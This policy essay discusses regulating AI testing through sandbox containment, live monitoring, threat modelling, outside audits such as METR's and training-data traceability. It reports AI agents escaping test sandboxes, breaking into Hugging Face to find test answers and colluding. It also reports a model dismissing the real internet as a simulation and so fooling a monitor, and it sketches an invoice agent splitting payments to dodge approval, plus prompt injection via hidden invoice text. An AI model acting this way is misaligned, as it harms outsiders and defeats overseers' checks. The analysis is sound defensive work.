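Good evidence supports the requirement for a solvable task. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that the agents discussed with each other while breaking the rules. AISI found something similar in some runs, where faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding its task. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, so checking that the task is solvable reduces the risk but does not remove it.

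Anthropic's practices also require the tester to first have the model under test attack the sandbox. The model looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape while people watch closely, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The trial runs without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. A capable model might find flaws that nobody knew about, which a fixed checklist could not do.

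Live monitoring matters because dangerous runs can be very rare. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, and for most tests the company had been reviewing only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random, and recognised every incident, would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six. Reading 10,000 would have raised the chance only to 36%. The six runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to act.

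The monitor should not depend on the agent's own account of what it is doing. When Anthropic later ran several monitors on the old transcripts, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviews reasoning after the event missed the worst case. The model's reasoning had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. A simple alarm on outgoing traffic cannot make that mistake, so a law should require such an alarm as well as the more sophisticated tools.

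Someone must also have the authority to respond to an alert. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because the people running a test usually want it to finish. If the same rule had been in place in May, it could have saved Hugging Face a lot of trouble.

The test record is the cheapest item in the table. The SC Media columnist compares it to a receipt. If a testing firm discovers three months later that it misconfigured an environment, it should be able to tell each customer whether their runs used the faulty version. For the loan agent, the record would list the versions of the model and the software around it, the accounts the agent could use, the network settings, and any point where a person stepped in.

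### How good the sandbox is

Regulators would also need a way to tell a good sandbox from a poor one. Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox as eight parts, written as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

For the bank's loan agent, they would be:

- U is the system under test, meaning the agent with its model and tools.
- E is the environment, which includes a mock credit bureau and a mock payment system.
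- B is the boundary that keeps the agent away from the bank's real accounts.
- C is the set of inputs that testers can vary, such as honest and fraudulent applications.
- M is the monitoring.
- I is the means of intervening, for example by cutting off the agent's access.
- A is the evidence that remains afterwards, including logs and settings.
- R is the risk left over, such as a kind of fraud that nobody thought to test.

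The paper sorts sandboxes into five overlapping types: simulations, digital twins of physical equipment, security sandboxes for staging attacks, regulatory sandboxes, and sandboxes for agents. Its threat model covers two kinds of harm. A system can reach outside the sandbox and hurt somebody. A system or an outside attacker can also corrupt the test itself, for example by altering a log or finding the answer key, so that the results look better than they should. OpenAI's agents did some of each when they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test.

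Singh and colleagues measure the evidence from a sandbox on fifteen dimensions, and the measures that count depend on the claim that someone wants to make. Their main rule is that a claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs:

strength of claim ≤ min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is the strength of one necessary kind of evidence. Suppose a reviewer grades the bank's sandbox from 0 to 4 and gives it 4 for containment, 3 for monitoring and 1 for realism, because all the fraudulent applications were crude. The claim that the test harmed nobody needs containment and monitoring, so it can score up to 3. The claim that the agent will catch fraudsters after launch needs monitoring and realism, so it can score no more than 1. An average of all three grades would be about 2.7, which would make the agent look far readier than it is.

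This rule would work well as a condition for release. The developer would state its claims about the system in real use and list the evidence each claim needs, and the regulator would look for the weakest item. People would still have to decide what evidence is necessary and how to grade it. Because a developer has a strong incentive to leave its weakest item off the list, the regulator should write the list for the most important claims.

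Containment is easier to grade by itself. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, recommends a scheme from March 2026 that divides a sandbox into seven layers, including the network, files and credentials, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A layer that enforces nothing gets 0, and one that the AI system can ignore gets 1. A rule that the core of the operating system enforces, and that nobody can undo once set, gets 3. An instruction to the agent to stay off the internet would get at most 1, although Anthropic is right to want one as an extra layer. The scheme is still under review, and a vendor has a commercial interest in such scores, but a regulator could use something like it to set a minimum score for each layer.

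### Proposals to make containment compulsory

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group often wary of new technology laws, wants a narrow rule for high-risk tests and tasks. In *EFF to Lawmakers* (2026), Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly propose requiring developers and deployers to isolate a system when they run a test or task that is highly likely to harm third parties. They urge Congress to focus on the risks the incidents demonstrated and to close gaps in existing law. They think stronger sandboxing and monitoring, both long-standing practices in computer security, could have prevented the Hugging Face incident or made it less serious.

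McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, take the same view and blame inadequate monitoring for the late discovery of most incidents. This describes Anthropic's case well, since checking whether a test can reach the internet is a basic security measure. At OpenAI, the criticism applies more to the managers, who had a warning in May, than to the engineers, whose sandbox failed because of previously unknown flaws.

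The EFF's approach covers dangerous tests whatever the size of the model, which avoids much of the argument about which models a law should cover. Its weakness is that the duty depends on the tester's own judgment of whether harm to third parties is likely. Anthropic believed that its tests were sealed simulations, so it would probably have judged such harm unlikely and concluded that the rule did not apply. A better trigger would be harder to misjudge, such as reducing a model's safeguards or asking it to attack a computer system.

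Dozens of public interest groups and academics want to go further. They asked Congress to investigate the incident and objected in a letter that companies can run such tests without "legally enforceable standards" for containment and oversight, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Lawmakers have also cited the incident in support of wider bills, including one on emergency shutdown. Australia's government has published non-binding guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*.

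India's option of sandbox testing would apply at a different stage, before release. It would help keep unsafe products away from the public and give Indian officials evidence about models built abroad. But it would not have covered the model that did most to compromise Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

The option could even lead to more accidents during testing, because it would require more dangerous tests. To find out whether a model can attack a power grid, testers have to ask it to try, usually with some of its safeguards off. If India requires testing before release, it should also require containment during the tests. This should include tests by the government's own AI Safety Institute, because AISI's experience shows that a public body can make the same mistakes as a company.

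### Realism, recognition and inspection

A sandbox cannot fully reproduce real conditions. The loan agent may handle a thousand invented applicants perfectly and then mishandle a real one whose documents are in an unfamiliar format. Sandboxing should therefore be the first stage of testing rather than the last. Passing would show that the agent is safe enough to try on a small scale, perhaps with low loan limits and a person approving each payment. Mistakes at that stage would help improve the next sandbox tests.

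Strict isolation can also make a test less informative. AISI allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a model that looks harmless without the internet might be dangerous with it. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations need a connection, and will work with testers to decide whether they can reliably stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It had also allowed access so that agents could download tools, but a stock of approved tools inside the sandbox would meet much of that need. Measuring how well a model can deceive people online is harder in isolation, but testers can recruit volunteers for that instead of using strangers who have not agreed to take part.

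A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. MINT Research's *AI Security and Frontier Hazards* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Meta's Muse model at first suspected a test in about 30% of cases. After the testers patched a flaw in the sandbox, it did so in only six of 321 runs, or about 2%. This is encouraging because it means careful engineering can make a test more convincing. But the figures count only suspicions that showed up in the evaluation, so they would miss any that the model gave no sign of.

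Anthropic's incidents show the opposite problem, in which a model treats the real world as a test. Its first report accepted that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. But the later assessment concludes that Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst case, reasoned in a biased way and disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so these results don't show how they would behave if the target were real.

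That uncertainty is a reason not to treat a good sandbox result as proof that a model is safe. It is also a strong argument for containment, because a sealed sandbox protects outsiders whether or not the model correctly identifies its environment. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Inspection is the hardest part of mandatory sandboxing. In *When AI goes rogue* (Harvard Gazette, 2026), Harvard computer scientist James Mickens finds the companies' accounts plausible but says outsiders cannot fully verify them. Companies have good reason not to publish detailed descriptions of their sandboxes, because doing so would help attackers, but it would also let more people find flaws. A sensible compromise is to show the details to an inspector in confidence and publish the results, including how many times a system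 left its permitted scope.

Regulators may not hear that a sandbox has failed. LawAI, a legal think tank, notes that frontier AI law requires developers to report four kinds of incident, and that three of them must involve actual injury or damage on a large scale. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, but excludes some behaviour during evaluations. A model could therefore break out of a sandbox and enter another company's systems without the developer having to report it. A containment duty should require developers to report any unauthorised contact with an outside system, even if it does no damage.

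Lack of expertise is harder to fix. AISI is one of the most capable public testers in the world, yet it needed about two months and help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre before it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Few regulators could judge whether a new sandbox would withstand a frontier model. But many requirements of a containment duty are much easier to check. An inspector can set off a practice alarm and time the response, pick an old test and see whether its record is complete, and ask for proof that the tester checked the network before each run. These checks would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests and the missing monitors in OpenAI's.

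Small companies can fairly object to the cost of sandboxing, but that cost depends on what they are testing. A start-up checking a loan agent needs a mock payment system and some invented customers, which most banks' software teams already have. A firm testing whether a frontier model can attack critical infrastructure needs far stronger isolation, and should not run the test if it cannot afford it.

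Systems that will deal with the public could go through both kinds of sandbox in turn. The bank would first test its agent in isolation, with loan applications designed to trick it. If the evidence were good enough, the bank would enter a regulatory sandbox and make a limited number of real loans under the central bank's supervision. An Indian law could require the isolated test and leave the supervised trial voluntary, as long as it used a different word for each.

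## Independent threat modelling and outside audit

A bank that tests its loan agent in a sandbox finds only the failures it thought to look for. If nobody considers that a fraudster might hide instructions to the agent in a scanned payslip, none of the test applications will contain such instructions, and the agent will pass. Testers therefore need a threat model, which traces the ways a system could cause harm, before they start so that they know where to look.

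A system's developers are badly placed to write its threat model alone, because they share the assumptions behind its design. For example, Anthropic's staff believed their cybersecurity tests had no internet connection, so they had little reason to ask what a model might do with one.

### A threat model for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose the bank has a second agent that pays its suppliers. It reads the invoices that arrive by email, matches each one to an order, and instructs the payment system. It can pay up to $10,000 without a person's approval. A threat model for this agent takes five steps:

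1. Decide what needs protecting, in this case the bank's money, the suppliers' account details and the payment records.
2. List who or what could do damage, including the agent itself.
3. Trace the routes that each of them could take.
4. Match each route with a safeguard, and check that the safeguard works.
5. Write down the risk that remains, and have someone with authority accept or refuse it.

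The finished model might include these entries:

| Who or what | Route | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster | Emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to change a supplier's account number | The agent cannot edit account details, and an employee phones the supplier about any change | The employee rings a number printed on the false invoice |
| A dishonest employee | Enters a fake order, then sends a matching invoice | One person enters an order and another approves it | The two work together |
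| The agent, by mistake | Gets no reply from the payment system and pays again | The payment system rejects an invoice number it has already paid | The supplier reissues the bill under a new number |
| The agent, on purpose | Splits a $40,000 invoice into five payments of $8,000 to avoid waiting for approval | The payment system adds up each supplier's payments over a week | The agent finds an employee's password and approves the payment itself |

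The case in the last row doesn't require malice. A manager may have told the agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and the approval step is keeping it from meeting that deadline.

METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic in the autumn, has examined this kind of threat in real companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's summary, which appears in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, groups the findings into means, motive and opportunity. For the invoice agent, the means would be its access to payments, the motive would be the Friday deadline, and the opportunity would be accounts that nobody checks until the end of the month.

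None of the remaining risks in the table has an obvious limit, so the bank should add one. Suppose the payment system caps withdrawals from the suppliers' account at $50,000 a day, whoever approves them, and staff check the payments every morning. A theft that the morning check catches would then cost about $50,000 at most, even if nobody had foreseen the method. Payments to a false account might look normal, though, and continue until the real supplier complained.

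Step 4 also requires someone to check the safeguards, because a threat model can include the right safeguards even if they don't work in practice. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rates the danger under four threat models, including misalignment in high-stakes settings and AI that automates AI research. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, and revised its rating for known chemical and biological threats as a result.

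### Three jobs that proposals run together

People who call for "independent scrutiny" usually mix up three jobs an outsider can do: drawing up the threat model, testing the system, and auditing whether the company followed its own policy.

| Job | Question | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | How could this system cause harm? | Whether the safeguards work |
| Testing | Does the harm happen when somebody tries to cause it? | Routes that nobody tested |
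| Audit | Did the company do what it promised? | Whether the promise was any good |

Suppose the bank's policy promises a monthly test of the invoice agent, and the bank runs all twelve tests in a year using only genuine invoices. An auditor would find that the bank had followed its policy, and a tester who repeated the work would find that the agent handles genuine invoices well. Only someone working on the threat model would ask why the tests included no forged invoices.

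The jobs also require different skills. An accountant could do much of the audit by comparing the policy with the bank's records. The threat model needs someone who knows how payment fraud works, and the tests need someone who can get a language model to misbehave. A law that requires "an independent assessment" without specifying which job will probably lead to an audit, because that is the cheapest and the easiest to write into a contract.

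### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose testers send the invoice agent 300 forged invoices and it refuses every one. If p is the agent's true failure rate and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that still fits the result reasonably well, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When the failure rate p is small, its 95% upper bound after n clean runs is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. An agent that pays 1% of forged invoices would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test runs without paying one.

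| Clean runs | Failure rate the result still allows | Failures that would mean in 10,000 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If the testers then fix the fault, they should start counting again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different version of the agent.

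Dangerous behaviour can be far rarer than 1%. Anthropic's break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, a tester would need about 70,000 new runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The six runs came from only three incidents, so they were not six independent events.

There are other ways the rule can make the agent look safer than it is. Sending the same forged invoice 300 times is closer to one test than to 300. If the software that grades the runs misses half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to 2%. A fraudster who finds a forgery that works can also send it repeatedly instead of picking invoices at random, so the average failure rate over 300 forgeries is a poor guide to how much he could steal.

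A few thousand varied tests and a daily cap may well be enough for the invoice agent. But no practical number of clean runs would be enough on its own for a frontier model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because one failure could be catastrophic. The developer would also need strong safeguards that don't depend on the model behaving well, and an outsider would need to check those too.

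### What makes an evaluator independent

Financial ties are the obvious test of an evaluator's independence. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's outside evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it discloses that the companies it works with have given it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. This support is much better than a fee, but a developer could still make METR's other work harder by withdrawing it.

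A company's power to choose its evaluator may affect independence more than payment does. If it can replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one, it has no need to censor findings. An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it is unpaid. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers, as do the companies required to hire auditors under the White House Accord.

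Access determines what an evaluator can find. If the company selects the documents, the evaluator can check whether their reasoning holds up but can't tell what the company has left out. Private interviews with staff help because an employee may mention a problem that isn't in any document.

The evaluator has to be free to publish. Even without a veto, a company can weaken a report by delaying publication until the model has been on sale for months, or by removing the figures and leaving a vague conclusion. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. These requests are modest, and disclosure would let readers take a report's gaps into account.

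### The duties in Europe and Illinois

The EU AI Act lets the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk carry out the required tests itself. The code of practice asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed, or the signatory looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, the signatory has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

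The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer little reason to help create more of them. The Act also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the developer would not choose these evaluators.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law, after California and New York, and the first to require outside audits. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

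The Act covers few companies because it applies only to large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, a scope MS Law Group calls deliberately narrow. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar apart from the audits. Like California's SB 53, the Illinois law requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill the legislature passed, lists requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

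Lawyers describe the audit in different ways. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", which sounds like testing. Cooley (2026) refers to audits of developers' compliance programmes, which is closer to the duty Levi and colleagues describe. The auditor checks whether the company meets its obligations and does not have to attack the model. The Act relies on disclosure for outside testing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that a developer must report how far third-party evaluators took part in its assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer that used none would presumably have to disclose this, and the embarrassment might persuade it to use them.

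A compliance audit can still catch serious problems. If a developer's framework promises classifiers against biological weapons, an auditor could look for a gap like the one that Anthropic missed for eleven months. The auditor would have a good chance of finding it by sampling logs from the whole year, but could miss it by inspecting only the current settings, because the fault might already have been fixed.

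The Illinois law has the same weakness as California's because the developer writes the framework. A company with a weak framework can pass an honest audit by following it. Illinois could fix this by also requiring an outside review of the threat model behind the framework, perhaps every two years, since threat models change more slowly than compliance records.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

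Dario Amodei wants AI companies to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares this to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. An inspector who is there every day can ask about a decision while people are still making it, whereas an annual auditor sees it later in a tidied-up document.

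Anthropic has started to put this into practice with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

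The company plans three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Who controls publication | Who is there now |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Carry out a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | See more information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public | Nobody named |
| Third | Work with access close to an employee's | Much the same as the second level | METR |

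SecureBio is in the least comfortable position because it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, the area where Anthropic had the classifier gap. A right to remove dangerous details would address the legitimate concern about publishing information on how to make such weapons. Anthropic's right to block the whole report goes much further. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

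METR's terms are much better. Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents or practices, and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms took some negotiation. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

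METR has less power than a bank inspector, who works for a public authority, has a legal right to be there, and can usually trigger an order if the bank ignores a warning. METR is there because Anthropic invited it. However, METR can publish its findings, while bank supervisors normally keep theirs confidential. The best law would combine the inspector's right of entry with METR's right to publish.

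### What METR found at Anthropic

METR conducted its largest investigation so far under an earlier agreement, which gave Anthropic wider powers to redact. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. This speedup matters for safety because it determines how long people have to prepare for the other dangers of AI.

METR's access was unusually broad. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it had access to, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation, internal surveys and documents, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The agreed scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive to share.

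METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. This estimate is based partly on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it holds this view tentatively because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more information arrived.

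Staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true, and all their work fed directly into better models, progress should have sped up by much more than a factor of two. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and speeding up one task doesn't help much if the next one is still slow.

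METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on this kind of evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey behind that conclusion had problems with sample size, framing and the detail of its questions. An auditor checking only whether Anthropic had published a risk report on time would have had no reason to notice these problems.

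The second review, published with the November assessment, covers the same part of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks that these models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

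METR could judge this because it had read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that version with the public report. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

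The case is a good argument for outside access. A reader of the public report would have concluded that the company was safely below two, while the company itself was unsure. Nothing in the public version was exactly false, so checking its text would not have revealed the difference.

METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which redacted most of the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still gives the main conclusions and describes in general terms which important evidence is missing, but an outside researcher can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusions. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another reader might have reached a different view.

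Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to move faster, increasing the danger that worries METR.

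This is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a government. Zvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A standing rule that gives a regulator the unredacted version of every outside assessment, and the public the redacted version, would be better. The regulator would have to protect very valuable secrets, but governments already hold weapon designs and the formulas of unapproved drugs.

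### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had nearly the opposite limits. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to gain an independent understanding of how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from cases marked in the text.

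According to Redwood Research's copy of the report (2026), the investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and most of the work concerned the last week of that period. It therefore excluded the warning that one OpenAI team had in late May. Six days was enough time to read many transcripts, but probably not enough to find out why the models had learned to behave this way.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation would cover the models involved, the active safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. It would examine whether the agents had deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower first report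 to give the public the basic facts quickly.

Aviation accident investigators publish early facts within weeks and the probable cause much later, and they need the airline's permission for neither. AI has no equivalent investigative body, and OpenAI decided how long its outside reviewers could stay.

### Conflicts of interest, scarce auditors and trade secrets

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to outside evaluators because he says they have conflicts of interest. This concern has some merit because AI safety is a small field in which evaluators and developers' safety staff often know each other. Evaluators may also gain influence when the risks look large, while developers have the opposite incentive.

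METR's record is a partial answer. It told the public that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, at a time when the company was preparing to sell shares. It also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, which an organisation intent on raising alarm would have been reluctant to do. But one organisation's good behaviour is not a safeguard, and it would be better if developers did not choose their own evaluators. A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each company and replace that evaluator every few years.

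Cooley notes that the Illinois law already requires large developers to pay assessments that support its administration. The state could use a similar levy to pay auditors, so that no auditor would depend on the company it was auditing. Developers could no longer pick the cheapest firm, and they might fairly ask for a right to object to an evaluator who works with a competitor.

Staffing is a harder problem. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, warns that the audit industry that SB 315 needs does not yet exist at scale. METR has placed six people in one company. At that rate, the six companies that signed the White House Accord would need 36 people who understand frontier models well enough to earn far more building them. Anthropic's other partnerships, including one with Faculty, which Accenture owns, may bring in larger firms. These could ease the staffing shortage, but they also sell services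 to the industry they would be judging, which again creates a conflict of interest.

Separating the three jobs would ease the shortage. Before 2028, accountants and security auditors can learn to check compliance records. The few people who can write a good threat model for a frontier system, or test such a system properly, could then concentrate on the handful of developers whose models might cause a catastrophe. The bank doesn't need any of them for its invoice agent, because it could ask a payment fraud specialist to review the table of routes and pay a security firm to attack the agent for a week.

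Trade secrets affect some subjects more than others. In METR's early 2026 study of four companies, each company could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cases it had marked. Rivals can't build a better model from that study's findings on whether agents might go out of control, but they would like to know what makes research faster, which was the subject of the November assessment. A law could therefore start by guaranteeing evaluators full freedom to publish on incidents, safeguards and agents' behaviour, and allow redactions only for the methods that make models more capable.

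## Training-data traceability

METR has suggested that a full investigation of an AI incident should try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. An investigator can do this only if the developer kept records of what went into those runs. For full traceability, the record for each item of data would show:

- where it came from, and when the developer collected it
- which licence or consent covers it
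- which filters it went through, and what they changed or removed
- who labelled it, and with what instructions
- whether an AI model wrote it, and which one
- which versions of the finished model trained on it

Outsiders usually learn little about the data a developer used. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks disclosures by how much access they give. At the lowest level, the developer only describes its data. Next is a membership query, which lets someone ask whether a particular document is in the data and get a yes or no. Above that are access to a sample and access to all the data. Current laws require descriptions, but none requires the membership query a novelist would need to find out whether a company used her book.

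### One blog post on its way into a model

Suppose a virologist writes a blog post about how her laboratory grows a flu virus. She owns the copyright, her name is personal data, and parts of the post might help someone do harm. A copyright lawyer, a privacy regulator and a biosecurity inspector could all have reasons to look for the post in a model's training data.

| Stage | What happens to the post | What the record should keep | How the trail can break |
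|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A crawler copies the page | Address, date and any opt-out from AI training | The crawler finds a copy on another site, without her opt-out |
| Cleaning | Software strips the layout and deletes duplicates | A link from the clean text to the original page | Her name and licence notice disappear with the page footer |
| Filtering | A classifier scores the text for quality and danger | The filter's version, the score and the decision | The developer keeps the surviving text but not the scores |
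| Rewriting | An AI model turns the post into questions and answers | Which post and which model each answer came from | The new text has no sentence in common with the old one |
| Training | The post goes into the model, mixed with billions of other texts | The order of the data and the saved copies of the model | The developer saves the mixture but not the order |
| Later versions | Another company fine-tunes the model | The parent of each new model | The second company knows only the parent's name |

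Rewriting causes the break that is hardest to repair, but traceability is often lost at the first stage. Many developers take web pages from Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes a new version with each crawl of the web. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) found that most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version. The virologist therefore could not tell whether the developer's copy dated from before or after her post.

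Training-data records are difficult to reconstruct later. The law firm Perkins Coie warned that developers might not have kept or documented their older training data. The finished model is little help, because every document adjusts the same set of parameters and nobody can identify which of those parameters hold a particular document.

### Fingerprints and signatures

The simplest technical aid is a standard documentation form. Researchers have proposed several, including datasheets for datasets and model cards, but developers often omit them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a large study of the Hugging Face platform in which only 44.2% of models had a model card.

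A form can be wrong, and its author can quietly change it. Cryptography helps with the second problem. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. A developer could use fingerprints to commit to a list of a million files without revealing any of them:

1. Compute the fingerprint of every file.
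2. Join the fingerprints in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves 500,000.
3. Repeat until only one fingerprint, called the root, is left. This takes 20 rounds, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, just over a million.
4. Publish the root before training starts.

This structure is a hash tree. To prove that the blog post is on the list, the developer sends the virologist the 20 fingerprints that the post's branch was paired with on the way up. She hashes her own copy, combines that fingerprint with the first of the 20, hashes the result, and repeats this with each remaining fingerprint in order. If the final result matches the published root, her post is on the list. The proof is 640 bytes long, and a proof for ten billion files would need only 34 fingerprints.

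A person can find a page in the developer's list of fingerprints only if her copy exactly matches the file the developer hashed, so the developer should hash each page as it is collected, before cleaning. If the developer also sorts the fingerprints, it can prove that a file is not on the list by showing the two adjacent fingerprints that the file's fingerprint would fall between.

None of these proofs shows that the developer trained only on the listed files. The developer could train on a pirated library and leave it off the list.

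Digital signatures identify who signed each record. A data supplier could sign a statement of what it licensed, and the engineer who ran a filter could sign the filter's settings. India's draft DEPA framework would also tag datasets so that they can be traced. A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be false.

### Checking that the list is complete

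One way to check a developer's list of training data is to re-run some of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used between them. An inspector then repeats the training for some of the intervals and checks whether each result matches the next saved copy. If the developer hid extra data in one of 1,000 intervals and the inspector repeated 50 at random, the inspector would have a 5% chance of picking the interval with the hidden data. Repeating 5% of a frontier model's training would also be very expensive.

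Shen and colleagues describe two other lines of research. The developer could prove mathematically that every training step used only data from the committed list, or train inside secure hardware that certifies what it ran. Both methods need more work before they suit the largest models.

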